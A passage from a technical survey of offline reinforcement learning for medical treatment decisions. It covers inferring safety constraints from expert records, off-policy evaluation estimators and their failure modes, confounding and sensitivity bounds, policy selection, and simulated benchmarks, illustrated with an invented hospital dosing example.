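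In the same simulations, OGSRL's patients spent about half as much time below the oxygen threshold as the clinicians' patients, and about a fifth less time below the urine threshold. The thresholds therefore reduced violations on average, but many remained. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that the guardian's boundary is hard for doctors to interpret. A doctor can judge whether 92% is a sensible oxygen limit but can't easily judge a density threshold in 15 dimensions.

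### Inferring limits from what experts avoid

Guidelines contain only some of the limits that doctors follow. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer the rest from demonstrations. It usually assumes that the reward is known and looks for courses of action that the expert avoids even though they would earn more reward. For example, if a driver who wants to arrive quickly always takes the longer of two bridges, the shorter one may be closed to cars.

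Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise with the maximum-entropy model. Let $R(\xi)$ be the total reward of a path $\xi$, and $C$ a set of forbidden states or actions. The probability that the expert takes a path that respects $C$ is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{Z(C)}$$

and the probability of a forbidden path is zero. $Z(C)$ adds up $\exp(R)$ over all permitted paths. Forbidding a path that nobody took makes $Z(C)$ smaller, so the demonstrations become more likely. The program looks for the few prohibitions that raise this likelihood most.

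Suppose 20 demonstrations each take one of two equally good routes, and nobody takes a third. If the third route is as good as the others, forbidding it makes the demonstrations about 3,300 times as likely. If its reward is higher by 1, the factor is about 28 million, so a prohibition explains the demonstrations very well. If its reward is lower by 3, the factor is only 1.6, because the experts had little reason to go that way. The factor is always above 1, so a program that added every prohibition that made the demonstrations more likely would forbid everything the experts never did. The developer therefore has to set a threshold.

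For larger problems, the program learns a cost function instead of testing prohibitions one at a time, as *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training alternates between two steps. The program first finds a good policy under the current cost. It then changes the cost to penalise what that policy does and the expert doesn't:

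$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\; J_c(\hat\pi) - J_c(\pi_E)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the program's policy and $\pi_E$ the expert's. The two steps repeat until the policy behaves like the expert. Early versions ran each new policy in a simulator or the real system to see where it went, including policies that broke limits the program hadn't yet discovered.

Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) removed that need in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* with ICSDICE, which uses only fixed records. It searches for patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's and treats them as evidence of a limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that ICSDICE still requires a second set of records, from policies that may have broken the limit. Someone had to take those risks earlier, and a hospital might not have such records.

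### The Constraint Transformer

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) applies offline ICRL to sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation. It begins with a problem in earlier work, where a reinforcement-learning program for sepsis chose vasopressor doses above 0.75 in 7.44% of cases, compared with 2.27% for physicians. The program also changed the dose suddenly in 21.00% of cases, compared with 2.45% for physicians.

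The paper's program, the Constraint Transformer, learns a cost to prevent such choices. An ordinary cost depends only on the current state and action, but whether a change in dose is sudden depends on the previous dose, so the program bases its cost on the history of states and treatments. It uses *attention*, the mechanism in language models that sets how much weight each earlier item gets, so a few critical moments can count for more than the rest.

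The program also needs examples of bad treatment to compare with the physicians' treatment. A generative model trained on the records produces high-reward treatment sequences that may break the unknown limits. Training then lowers the cost of the physicians' sequences and raises the cost of the generated ones. Finally, the program optimizes a policy for reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit.

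Generating the violations has the advantage of harming no patients. But the generated sequences count as unsafe because they depart from what physicians did, not because anyone observed harm. The program would not distinguish a treatment better than the physicians' from a harmful one, so it could learn to forbid the better treatment.

Fang and colleagues report that the Constraint Transformer cut unsafe vasopressor choices to zero. However, its highest dose was only 0.11, about a seventh of the unsafe threshold, and a program that never gave the drug would also have scored zero. Physicians exceeded the threshold in 2.27% of cases. If those were patients whose blood pressure was collapsing, a maximum of 0.11 might have left them badly undertreated, so the result doesn't establish that avoiding high doses was safe.

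The paper's main measure of quality, $\omega$, doesn't settle this. It rises when a policy agrees with the physicians' doses in patients who survived. A policy that gave almost no vasopressor still scored 59.85 on the vasopressor part. Patients who survive presumably tend to need less of the drug, so a policy that gives hardly any will agree with much of their treatment.

In the invented hospital, a policy can agree with the doctors more often and still save fewer patients. Of the 777 survivors, 458 had the standard dose, so a policy of giving everyone that dose agrees with the doctors for 59% of survivors. A policy that copies the doctors' usual choices, standard for mild cases and high for severe ones, agrees for 88%. But if the recorded rates are right, the first policy would save 86.0% of patients and the second 78.0%. If the ten severe patients on the standard dose were not typical,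 the order could reverse, but the scores from $\omega$ would not change.

The inferred cost also raised the Constraint Transformer's overall $\omega$ by only 1.1 points over a version with no cost. The Constraint Transformer did worst of the policies compared on a doubly robust estimate, which uses the records to predict what a policy would achieve. Such estimates have their own problems, which the next section discusses. The paper therefore gives good evidence that an inferred cost can change what a program recommends, but very little evidence that the change would help patients.

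### A limit, a habit or a shortage

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) shows the basic difficulty on a grid of 36 squares. Simulated experts walked from one corner to the opposite one. One type preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter water. The program received ten paths from each type, without labels identifying the type of expert. It sorted the paths into groups, estimated each group's preferences and searched for prohibitions common to both.

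The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares, including one near the top right. The experts had no reason to visit those squares, so none of the 20 paths crossed them, and the program wrongly inferred that they were forbidden too. A program trained on hospital records could make the same error with a drug that doctors rarely think of.

Demonstrations from people with different goals can help separate safety rules from habits. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) notes that an inferred constraint may forbid any high-reward behaviour the expert didn't choose, and so uses demonstrations from several tasks. If surgeons, intensive-care doctors and anaesthetists all avoid the same combination of drugs for patients with different needs, the combination is more likely to be dangerous. They could still all be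 mistaken, because doctors read the same textbooks.

Demonstrations may also lack an action because the experts were unable to take it, which looks much like a limit they were observing. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies experts whose controls don't let them use the full abilities of a robot arm. Their demonstrations reach the goal by clumsy routes, and a program that treated the missing movements as forbidden would never find better ones. The paper's method instead rewards progress towards the goal and lets the robot explore quicker routes. A hospital that couldn't get enough of a drug for two years would have similar gaps in its records, but it can't let a program explore to find out which gaps matter.

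In the invented hospital, an ICRL program with survival as its reward might infer a limit on how often doctors can use the standard dose in severe cases. An absolute ban is ruled out because ten of those patients got that dose. The possible limit adds another explanation for the doctors' choices to those that already make an inferred reward ambiguous.

As with inferred rewards, records from before and after a change can help. If doctors began to prescribe a drug once it became plentiful, they hadn't prescribed it earlier because of a shortage. If they kept avoiding it even when a patient had every reason to receive it, they were more likely following a limit. The hospital can also check its written protocols, which is a small effort compared with the harm of treating patients under a rule that doesn't exist.

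### Learning limits from safe records alone

Zhang and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, tries to learn limits without records of unsafe behaviour. If an expert could get more reward by changing an action slightly, and doesn't, some limit must be stopping them. Someone who always drives at exactly 50 kilometres an hour on an empty road, despite wanting to arrive sooner, is probably at a speed limit. At such a point, the constraint balances the pull of the reward. The program uses the equations for this balance, known in optimisation as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, to find where the expert was up against a limit.

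The program first fits a model of the system around the expert's paths. It then trains a neural network to represent the constraint, so that the expert's actions satisfy approximate versions of these conditions. It also uses the model to generate small variations on the expert's paths that would have earned more reward, and trains the network to treat them as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues report that in simulated robot tasks, this recovered constraints more accurately and led to safer policies than earlier offline ICRL methods. They also report that it needed less data, all of it safe.

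The method needs experts who are close to optimal for the reward it assumes. If a physician could have done better with better knowledge, the program would infer a limit where there was room for improvement. The paths it generates also stay near the demonstrations, because the learned model is only accurate there, so it can infer little about dangers further away. These assumptions suit robots with smooth, predictable movements better than they suit patients.

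*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) takes a less strict approach. Its program, SafeQIL, learns a single value for each action that combines expected reward with an assessment of how safe the state is. It can take a potentially unsafe step if that makes a high-reward path much more likely. This avoids excessive caution, but the policy no longer has a limit that holds whatever the reward.

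*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares inferring a separate constraint with folding it into a corrected reward. The corrected reward takes less data to learn, but it may not keep a policy safe in a new environment, where a separate constraint transfers better. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification* shows that even separately inferred constraints can become unreliable and lead to unsafe movements when the deployment environment differs from the training environment. It proposes training against an imagined opponent that alters how the system responds.

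A hospital could therefore treat inferred limits as suggestions for its doctors to review. A doctor can accept, correct or reject a rule such as "never raise this drug's dose by more than half in four hours", and a filter can then enforce it exactly. The Constraint Transformer's cost function is a neural network that takes a patient's whole history as input, so someone would first have to turn it into rules like this.

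## Estimating a policy's value without running it

A hospital will want to know how many patients would survive under a new policy before doctors use it. *Off-policy evaluation* (OPE) estimates this from the records of patients whose doctors followed a different policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as easier than finding the best policy, because the records only have to cover what the proposed policy would do. Records that are too limited for learning a better policy may still help evaluate a proposed one.

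The greedy policy from the invented hospital gives everyone the standard dose. Its value is uncertain because 490 of the 1,000 patients got the high dose, and nobody knows how they would have done on the standard dose.

### Reweighting the patients

*Importance sampling* uses the patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. It counts each of them more heavily the rarer the doctors' choice was. If $G_i$ is the total reward for patient $i$ and there are $n$ patients, the estimate is

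$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

The doctors gave the standard dose to 500 of 600 mild patients, so each of those 500 gets a weight of 600/500 = 1.2. They gave it to 10 of 400 severe patients, so each of those 10 gets a weight of 400/10 = 40. Patients on the high dose get a weight of zero. The estimate is (1.2 × 450 + 40 × 8) / 1,000, or 86%.

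Each of the ten severe patients moves that figure by 4 percentage points. If two more of them had died, the estimate would have been 78%, almost the same as the doctors' 77.7%. The *effective sample size* measures this dependence on a few patients:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (500 × 1.2² + 10 × 40²), or about 60, so the 1,000 records give roughly as precise an estimate as 60 patients treated under the new policy would.

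Importance sampling is unbiased if the behaviour policy is known, as *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes, so its errors average out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be absurd. Suppose the doctors give severe patients the standard dose 2.5% of the time in the long run, but by chance 15 patients got it instead of the expected ten, and 12 of them survived. The estimated survival rate across all patients would then be 102%.

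*Weighted importance sampling* avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the same example, it gives 85%. The estimate always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes and usually varies less, but it has some bias, which shrinks as the number of records grows. If only one patient's treatment matched the policy, the estimate would be that patient's outcome. With the original table, the weights add up to exactly 1,000, so both versions give 86%.

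### Weights multiply over many decisions

A patient's weight is the product of one ratio per decision. Suppose doctors choose the new policy's treatment 80% of the time at every step. Over 20 decisions, only 1.2% of patients would match the policy throughout, and each would have a weight of about 87. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, about one patient in a million would match. Recording decisions every hour instead of every four hours adds more ratios to the product.

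*Per-decision importance sampling* weights each reward using only the decisions made up to and including that step. This helps in diabetes treatment, where every glucose reading can have its own reward, but not when the only reward is survival at the end. Another remedy is to soften the policy by giving its unchosen actions a small probability, often 1% in total. Tang and Wiens (2021) explain in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that patients whose treatment departed from the policy then still count a little, although the estimate is for the softened policy.

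In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested these estimators on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients, with up to 20 decisions per patient. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with later rewards discounted. They split the records at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and evaluating it on the rest. The unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100.

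The weighted estimates were more plausible, but they didn't show clear differences among the learned policy, the physicians' own policy, random treatment and no treatment. One weighted estimator that also used a learned model seemed to show an advantage for the learned policy, but this disappeared with a weighted estimator that didn't use the model.

### Predicting the outcome instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids the product of weights. It trains a new $Q$ for the policy in question, moving $Q(s,a)$ towards

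$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

This target differs from Q-learning's only in that it averages over the actions the policy would take next instead of taking the maximum. The estimate of the policy's value is the average $Q$ over patients' first states and the policy's first actions.

With a table, FQE gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80%, which is 86% again. With a neural network, the estimate depends on how the network fills gaps in the data. It might learn from the mild cases that the standard dose is 5 points better, apply that difference to severe cases, and predict 65% survival where the records show 80%. The overall estimate would then be 80%, and it would barely change if one more of the ten patients died. FQE thus has less variance than importance sampling, but it can be biased wherever the network extrapolates, and more computation doesn't reveal the bias.

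The $Q$ that trained a policy tends to overestimate the policy's value, because training favours actions that happened to turn out well and the same patients' data are then used to evaluate them. Suppose the standard dose really saves 60% of severe patients, but eight of the ten who received it in the training data survived. The policy would then look 8 points better than it is. A fresh sample would not be biased toward the chosen treatment in this way. Training values also aren't comparable across methods, since conservative Q-learning lowers its values on purpose. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) therefore refits each candidate's $Q$ with FQE on records kept out of training.

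A learned model can overestimate a policy's value in the same way. In their sepsis test, Gottesman and colleagues estimated that the physicians' policy was worth about 30 points, given a mortality of 21%. The model valued the learned policy at about 70. They approximated the value of zero mortality as about 50, so the model was predicting that every patient would survive and also leave intensive care much sooner.

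Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, found the same circularity in research on weaning patients off heart pumps. One study of 379 patients tested its model's forecasts on held-out patients, but then used the same model to estimate the treatment policy's value. The held-out test shows that the model forecasts well when doctors treat patients as they usually do, but gives little evidence about what happens when a policy departs from that practice.

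### Combining weights and predictions

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. In the notation of *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the estimate at each step is

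$$V_{\text{DR}}(s) = \hat V(s) + \rho\left[r + \gamma V_{\text{DR}}(s') - \hat Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action. The bracket is the amount by which the prediction missed.

The network that predicted 65% survival for severe patients on the standard dose gave an overall estimate of 80%. Its prediction implied that 6.5 of the ten would survive, but eight did. With a weight of 40, the correction is 40 × 1.5 / 1,000, or 6 points, which restores the estimate to 86%.

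The method also works when the prediction is right but the weight is wrong. Suppose the program wrongly estimates that doctors gave 5% of severe patients the standard dose. The weight falls from 40 to 20, and plain importance sampling drops to 70%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 86%, because the prediction has no average error for the weight to multiply. If the prediction and the weight are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is 83%.

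In a hospital, both parts may well be wrong, because the program has to estimate the doctors' probabilities as well as the outcomes. The correction also still comes from ten patients. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) proves that one such estimator always has higher variance than the prediction alone, though it can have lower variance than importance sampling.

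Estimators can disagree badly on real records. Chun's (2026) master's thesis, *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, applied two estimators to policies learned from 54,551 intensive-care stays, which averaged about 103 hourly decisions each. For the conservative Q-learning policy, weighted importance sampling gave a value of −0.008 and FQE −97.7. Both should estimate the same total reward, so at least one is far off unless they used different scales. Chun concluded that neither estimator clearly distinguished the policies from one another.

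### What the records cannot confirm

All these estimators need three assumptions before their results say anything about cause and effect:

- *Positivity* is the statistical name for the basic coverage condition, that doctors had some chance of choosing whatever the new policy would choose. Developers can check this by counting in a small table, but with detailed charts the check depends on a model of which patients are similar.
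- *Consistency* means that the recorded action is the same treatment as the policy's action. It fails if "standard dose" in the chart covers both slow and fast infusions and the program would order only slow ones. More detailed records can expose such differences, but a developer mostly has to rule them out by defining the treatments carefully.
- *No unmeasured confounding* means that the state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. It has to hold at every decision. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm it, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of the disease.

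Even with a complete chart, a developer can lose this information when compressing the chart into a state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. These policies can't all be right about the same patients, so a precise value estimate for any one of them would offer limited reassurance.

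### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A *sensitivity analysis* asks how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a result. Epidemiologists often report an *E-value*. If the risk of a bad outcome is $RR$ times as high in one group as in another, and $RR$ is above 1, the E-value is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

Among the invented severe patients, 40% died on the high dose and 20% on the standard dose, so $RR$ is 2 and $E$ is about 3.4. A hidden factor couldn't explain the whole difference if it was less than 3.4 times as common in one dose group as in the other and multiplied the risk of death by less than 3.4. But being able to sit up and talk might easily be that strongly related to both the dose and survival.

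The E-value also depends on whether the researcher compares death rates or survival rates. The ratio of the survival rates, 80% to 60%, gives an E-value of only 2. Only ten patients got the standard dose, so the 95% interval for the ratio of death rates includes 1, and chance alone could explain the difference.

Bounds are more useful for estimating a policy's value. The previous worst-case calculation allowed unlimited confounding, so the survival rate under "standard dose for all" could be anywhere from 45.8% to 94.8%. A milder version assumes that a hidden factor can multiply or divide a patient's odds of getting the standard dose by at most $\Lambda$.

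In the ordinary estimate, each severe patient on the standard dose stands for themselves and 39 patients on the high dose. Under the new assumption, the two who died might each stand for as many as $39\Lambda$ others, and the eight survivors for correspondingly fewer. Applying the same reasoning to the mild patients gives a lowest possible survival, per 1,000 patients, of

$$948 - 88\Lambda$$

for values of $\Lambda$ from 1 to 4. With no confounding, $\Lambda = 1$ and the answer is 860. At $\Lambda = 2$ it is 772, just below the doctors' 777. A factor that doubled some patients' odds could therefore wipe out the predicted gain. Over several decisions, small effects can compound: a factor of 1.2 at each of ten steps multiplies to about 6.

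Some methods try to correct for the hidden factor instead of bounding its effect. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops estimators for settings where the record shows only part of the state. Its sepsis simulation had 2,880 states, but the estimators could distinguish only 1,440. Such methods replace the assumption that nothing is missing with assumptions about how the recorded measurements relate to what is missing. A hospital would need medical grounds for those assumptions too.

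### Lower bounds and abstaining

A cautious hospital could require a *high-confidence lower bound*, a figure that the policy's true value will exceed with, say, 95% probability. It would adopt the policy only if that figure were above the doctors' survival rate. One general bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts a margin from the importance-sampling estimate:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} - w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

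where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the invented hospital, the margin is 155 percentage points, so the bound is useless.

A bound designed for survival rates works better. A one-sided version of Wilson's formula gives a survival rate of at least 54% for severe patients on the standard dose. If the survival rate for mild patients is exactly right, overall survival is at least 75.6%. That is below 77.7%, so the hospital would keep its current policy. With 80 survivors out of 100 instead of eight out of ten, the bound on overall survival would rise to 83.1% and the new policy would pass. But the bound allows only for chance, so the policy would pass even if all the patients on the standard dose had been sitting up and talking.

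A program can also *abstain*, or hand a decision back to the doctor, when the records contain too few similar cases. Li and colleagues recommend this for any action never observed in comparable patients, and they want researchers to report the effective sample size with every estimate. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these rules in heart-pump treatment.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, suggest discarding estimated weights whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the records. The invented hospital's weights would pass either test, with 6%. For severe patients alone, the effective sample size is 10 out of 400, or 2.5%, which fails the stricter one. A single overall figure can therefore hide the group with the least evidence.

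If the program abstains on severe cases, the hospital should evaluate the program and the doctors together. Mild patients on the standard dose keep their weight of 1.2, and every severe patient gets a weight of 1, because the doctors treat them as before. The estimated survival rate is 78.2%, and the effective sample size rises from 60 to 893. The predicted gain is much smaller, but the estimate no longer depends on ten people.

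### Choosing among many policies

Developers usually train several policies, varying the algorithm, network size and degree of pessimism, and keep the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose a hospital compares 20 policies that are all exactly as good as the doctors, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, about the same as for "standard dose for all". If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 87% on average, more than 9 points too high. Policies trained on the same patients tend to share errors, which reduces the effect. Traders call a similar mistake backtest overfitting.

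Tang and Wiens divide the records into two parts, one for training the candidate policies and one for ranking them, so no policy is ranked on the records it was trained on. The top policy's estimate is still biased upward, because the policy was chosen for having the highest estimate. Removing this bias requires a third set of records, used for neither training nor ranking. In the invented hospital, splitting the records into three equal sets would leave only three or four severe patients on the standard dose in each.

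Alternatively, the hospital can use all its records to compare the policies and require higher confidence in each lower bound. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have an error probability of 0.25%. With Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the same margin then takes twice as many records as for one policy. Either correction has to count every policy the developers tried, including those they discarded.

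Choosing an estimator also involves a tradeoff between accuracy and computation. On a simulated sepsis task, Tang and Wiens found that FQE ranked policies best, but it requires training a new network for each candidate. Weighted importance sampling needs only one model of the doctors' choices, however many policies there are. They therefore propose using a faster estimator to drop the weak candidates and a more accurate one to choose among the rest.

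An estimator that is wrong by the same amount for every policy still ranks them correctly, so a good ranking doesn't require accurate values. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured the error in the estimated values on four simulated tasks. Their method, InCOPE, is a network trained on thousands of invented decision problems with known answers. The table gives the average error for small sets of records, in each task's units of reward.

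| Estimator | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| FQE | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Learned model | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| InCOPE, trained for the task | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |

No standard estimator was best throughout, so a developer can't choose one in advance. InCOPE's low error on the sepsis task should be interpreted cautiously. When Yu and colleagues retrained it without any records from the task at hand, its error in a separate test rose only from 0.072 to 0.093, less than the variation between training runs. Most of its accuracy in that test seems to come from the invented problems. A hospital whose patients differed from those in the invented problems could get an estimate that looked precise but depended little on its own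 records.

Developers must also choose among versions of the same estimator, such as FQE networks of different sizes. Using held-out records to choose is harder than in supervised learning. Suppose half of all patients are stable the next morning and survive, while the other half are unstable and die, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The correct values are 0.5 on the first day, then 1 for stable patients and 0 for unstable ones. A natural test is the squared difference between each value and the reward plus the next value, with lower scores being better. The correct values score 0.25 per patient over the two steps, because nobody can predict on the first day which half a patient will be in. Incorrect values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 score 0.125, so they look better.

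Van der Laan and colleagues avoid this by comparing candidates in pairs. For each pair, they multiply one candidate's one-step errors by the difference between the two candidates' values, then average the result over the held-out records. Random variation in the next state tends to cancel because the errors are not squared. If the second candidate is close to the truth, the difference approximates the first one's mistake, so a large average indicates that the first is wrong. They subtract a penalty that allows for imperfect candidates, then choose the candidate whose largest result across its comparisons is smallest. Under the paper's assumptions, the part of the error due to limited held-out records grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

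On a simulated hopper, the method's choice had an average error of 1.78 points in estimating the policy's value, compared with 6.75 for the squared-error test and 2.46 for the best earlier tournament. On a harder benchmark with 220 settings, the new method and the earlier tournaments all had average errors of about 0.6 times the gap between the best and worst policies' values, and a selection method can't do much better than its candidates.

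In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt (2026) considers it risky to deploy a policy based on such estimates alone. His method first ranks the candidate policies with OPE, then uses a limited number of real interactions to test and improve those that look promising or whose value remains uncertain. This could suit a machine that tolerates a few bad runs, but in a hospital it would amount to a clinical trial and need the same safeguards.

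## Experiments in simulators that stand in for the real system

Researchers can't check an off-policy estimate against the truth without running the policy, so they experiment on systems they can simulate. They run some policy in the simulator, give the learner only the recorded data, and then run the learned policy in the simulator to score it. They can do thousands of runs with little effort and no harm to anyone, so they can measure the policy's true value in the simulated world almost exactly.

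The invented hospital is small enough to try this on paper. Suppose a developer sets the true survival rate of severe patients on the standard dose, draws outcomes for ten such patients, and repeats the draw many times, keeping the other records fixed. The greedy policy switches severe patients to the standard dose if at least seven of the ten survive. The pessimistic policy, which compares the lower ends of the Wilson intervals, switches them only if at least nine survive.

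| True survival on the standard dose | Better choice | Greedy policy switches | Pessimistic policy switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Keep the high dose | 27% of the time | 2% of the time |
| 80% | Switch | 88% of the time | 38% of the time |

A hospital with one set of records could never observe these error rates. But the developer chose the 55% and 80% figures, and the exercise doesn't show which is closer to the truth, so the design tests methods but not the policies they produce for real patients. A developer who had an accurate simulator of those patients could simply train the policy in it.

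### Benchmarks for offline learning

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is an early set of benchmarks built on this design. The researchers considered scoring policies on real data but judged off-policy evaluation too unreliable. In a 2017 advertising contest with an unusually large dataset, the estimates varied so much that the top entries were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline.

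Most D4RL datasets contain about a million steps from simulated robots, mazes, traffic or driving. Some of the datasets came from partially trained policies and others from hand-written controllers. People supplied 25 demonstrations for each robotic-hand task.

The offline methods of the time matched the expert when they had expert data, and they improved on data from a half-trained program. But when half the data came from expert runs and half from mediocre ones, they did only about as well as with mediocre runs alone, except on the hopper. They also struggled with small sets of human demonstrations and with data that had not been collected for the task. Hospital records are more like these harder datasets.

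Fu and colleagues also objected that many researchers tuned their programs by running each version in the simulator and keeping the settings that scored best, which a hospital can't do. D4RL therefore has some tasks for tuning and others for the final scores. The datasets are still in use. *Minari* (2026) describes a public library of 338 datasets, 31 of them from D4RL, with the scripts that generated them.

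The D4RL benchmark left out finance, health care and industry. In *NeoRL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier benchmarks also had unrealistically varied data, because operators of a real system can't try unusual actions just to see what happens. Their tasks include industrial control and trading. In the paper's first version (2021), simple behaviour cloning beat the offline reinforcement-learning methods on nearly half the tasks.

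Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *NeoRL-2*, with seven simulated tasks that reproduce problems they had met in practice. Some actions take effect only after a delay, so the current readings aren't enough to predict the next state. Outside factors also disturb the system, some safety limits are hard to judge while the program is acting, and the data come from cautious controllers that rarely depart from their usual settings. Current methods often struggled to outperform the policy that produced the data, so a plant that replaced its working controller with one of them would often gain little or nothing.

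Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, report the best overall results on D4RL and NeoRL-2. Their method adjusts how closely the policy follows the data. For a given $Q$, the policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\pi_\beta(a \mid s)^{\lambda/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are and $\lambda$ how much the behaviour policy counts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the recorded survival rates, 88% of severe patients in the invented hospital would get the standard dose at $\lambda = 0$, where the doctors' preferences don't count as long as they sometimes used the dose. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula is the same as implicit Q-learning's with $\beta = 10$, so the share is again 16%, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ it falls to 0.5%. Training raises $\lambda$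 when the policy's choices become too unusual by the doctors' standards and lowers it when they are more conventional than necessary. Someone still has to decide how unusual is too unusual.

### Keeping to a limit

A benchmark that scores only reward can't show whether a policy is safe, so *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also records a cost in 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. The researchers trained policies under different cost limits and collected over 75,000 runs, some safe and some not. Researchers still test methods on these tasks, as in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

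The table gives averages for representative tasks from two of the three simulators. A reward of 1 matches the best reward recorded for the task, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Robots: reward | Robots: cost | Driving: reward | Driving: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 2.09 |
| Cloning only the safe runs | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
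| BCQ with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.41 | 2.88 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| Constraints-penalised Q-learning | 0.36 | 3.15 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

Cloning only the safe runs met the limit in most tasks but earned a lower reward. The method is easy to use in a hospital that records the harm in question. But a policy cloned from safe runs can still be unsafe. On one hard driving task, it reached 3.25 times the limit, perhaps because small mistakes led it into situations that no safe run contained.

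The Constrained Decision Transformer, which treats a run as a sequence and predicts the next action, had the best overall balance, but it exceeded the limit by 60% or more on some robot tasks, which its average doesn't show. The Q-learning methods were sometimes reckless and sometimes too cautious, which Liu and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated cost. An error in estimated reward often leaves the choice of action unchanged, but when there is a cost limit, underestimating the cost can remove the penalty altogether, and overestimating it can rule out useful actions.

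Relabelling some unsafe runs as safe and highly rewarding caused several methods to earn less reward and exceed the safety limits by more. Missing entries in a hospital's records of side effects could have the same result.

### EpiCare: simulated long-term care

In *EpiCare* (2024), Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built a simulator for illnesses in which a doctor tries one treatment after another. By default, an illness has 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms, which overlap between states. Each treatment usually cures only one or two of the states. A patient can have up to eight courses of treatment, and the episode ends early if the patient recovers or a symptom becomes dangerously severe. Recovery brings a large reward, a dangerous symptom brings an equally large penalty, and treatments and milder symptoms bring smaller penalties. The highest possible total reward is 100.

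The researchers generated eight such illnesses at random and simulated a clinical trial of 131,072 patients for each. Each trial assigned treatments at random, with higher probability for those that work better on average. The researchers then used the results to train five offline reinforcement-learning methods, behaviour cloning, and a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network and no pessimism.

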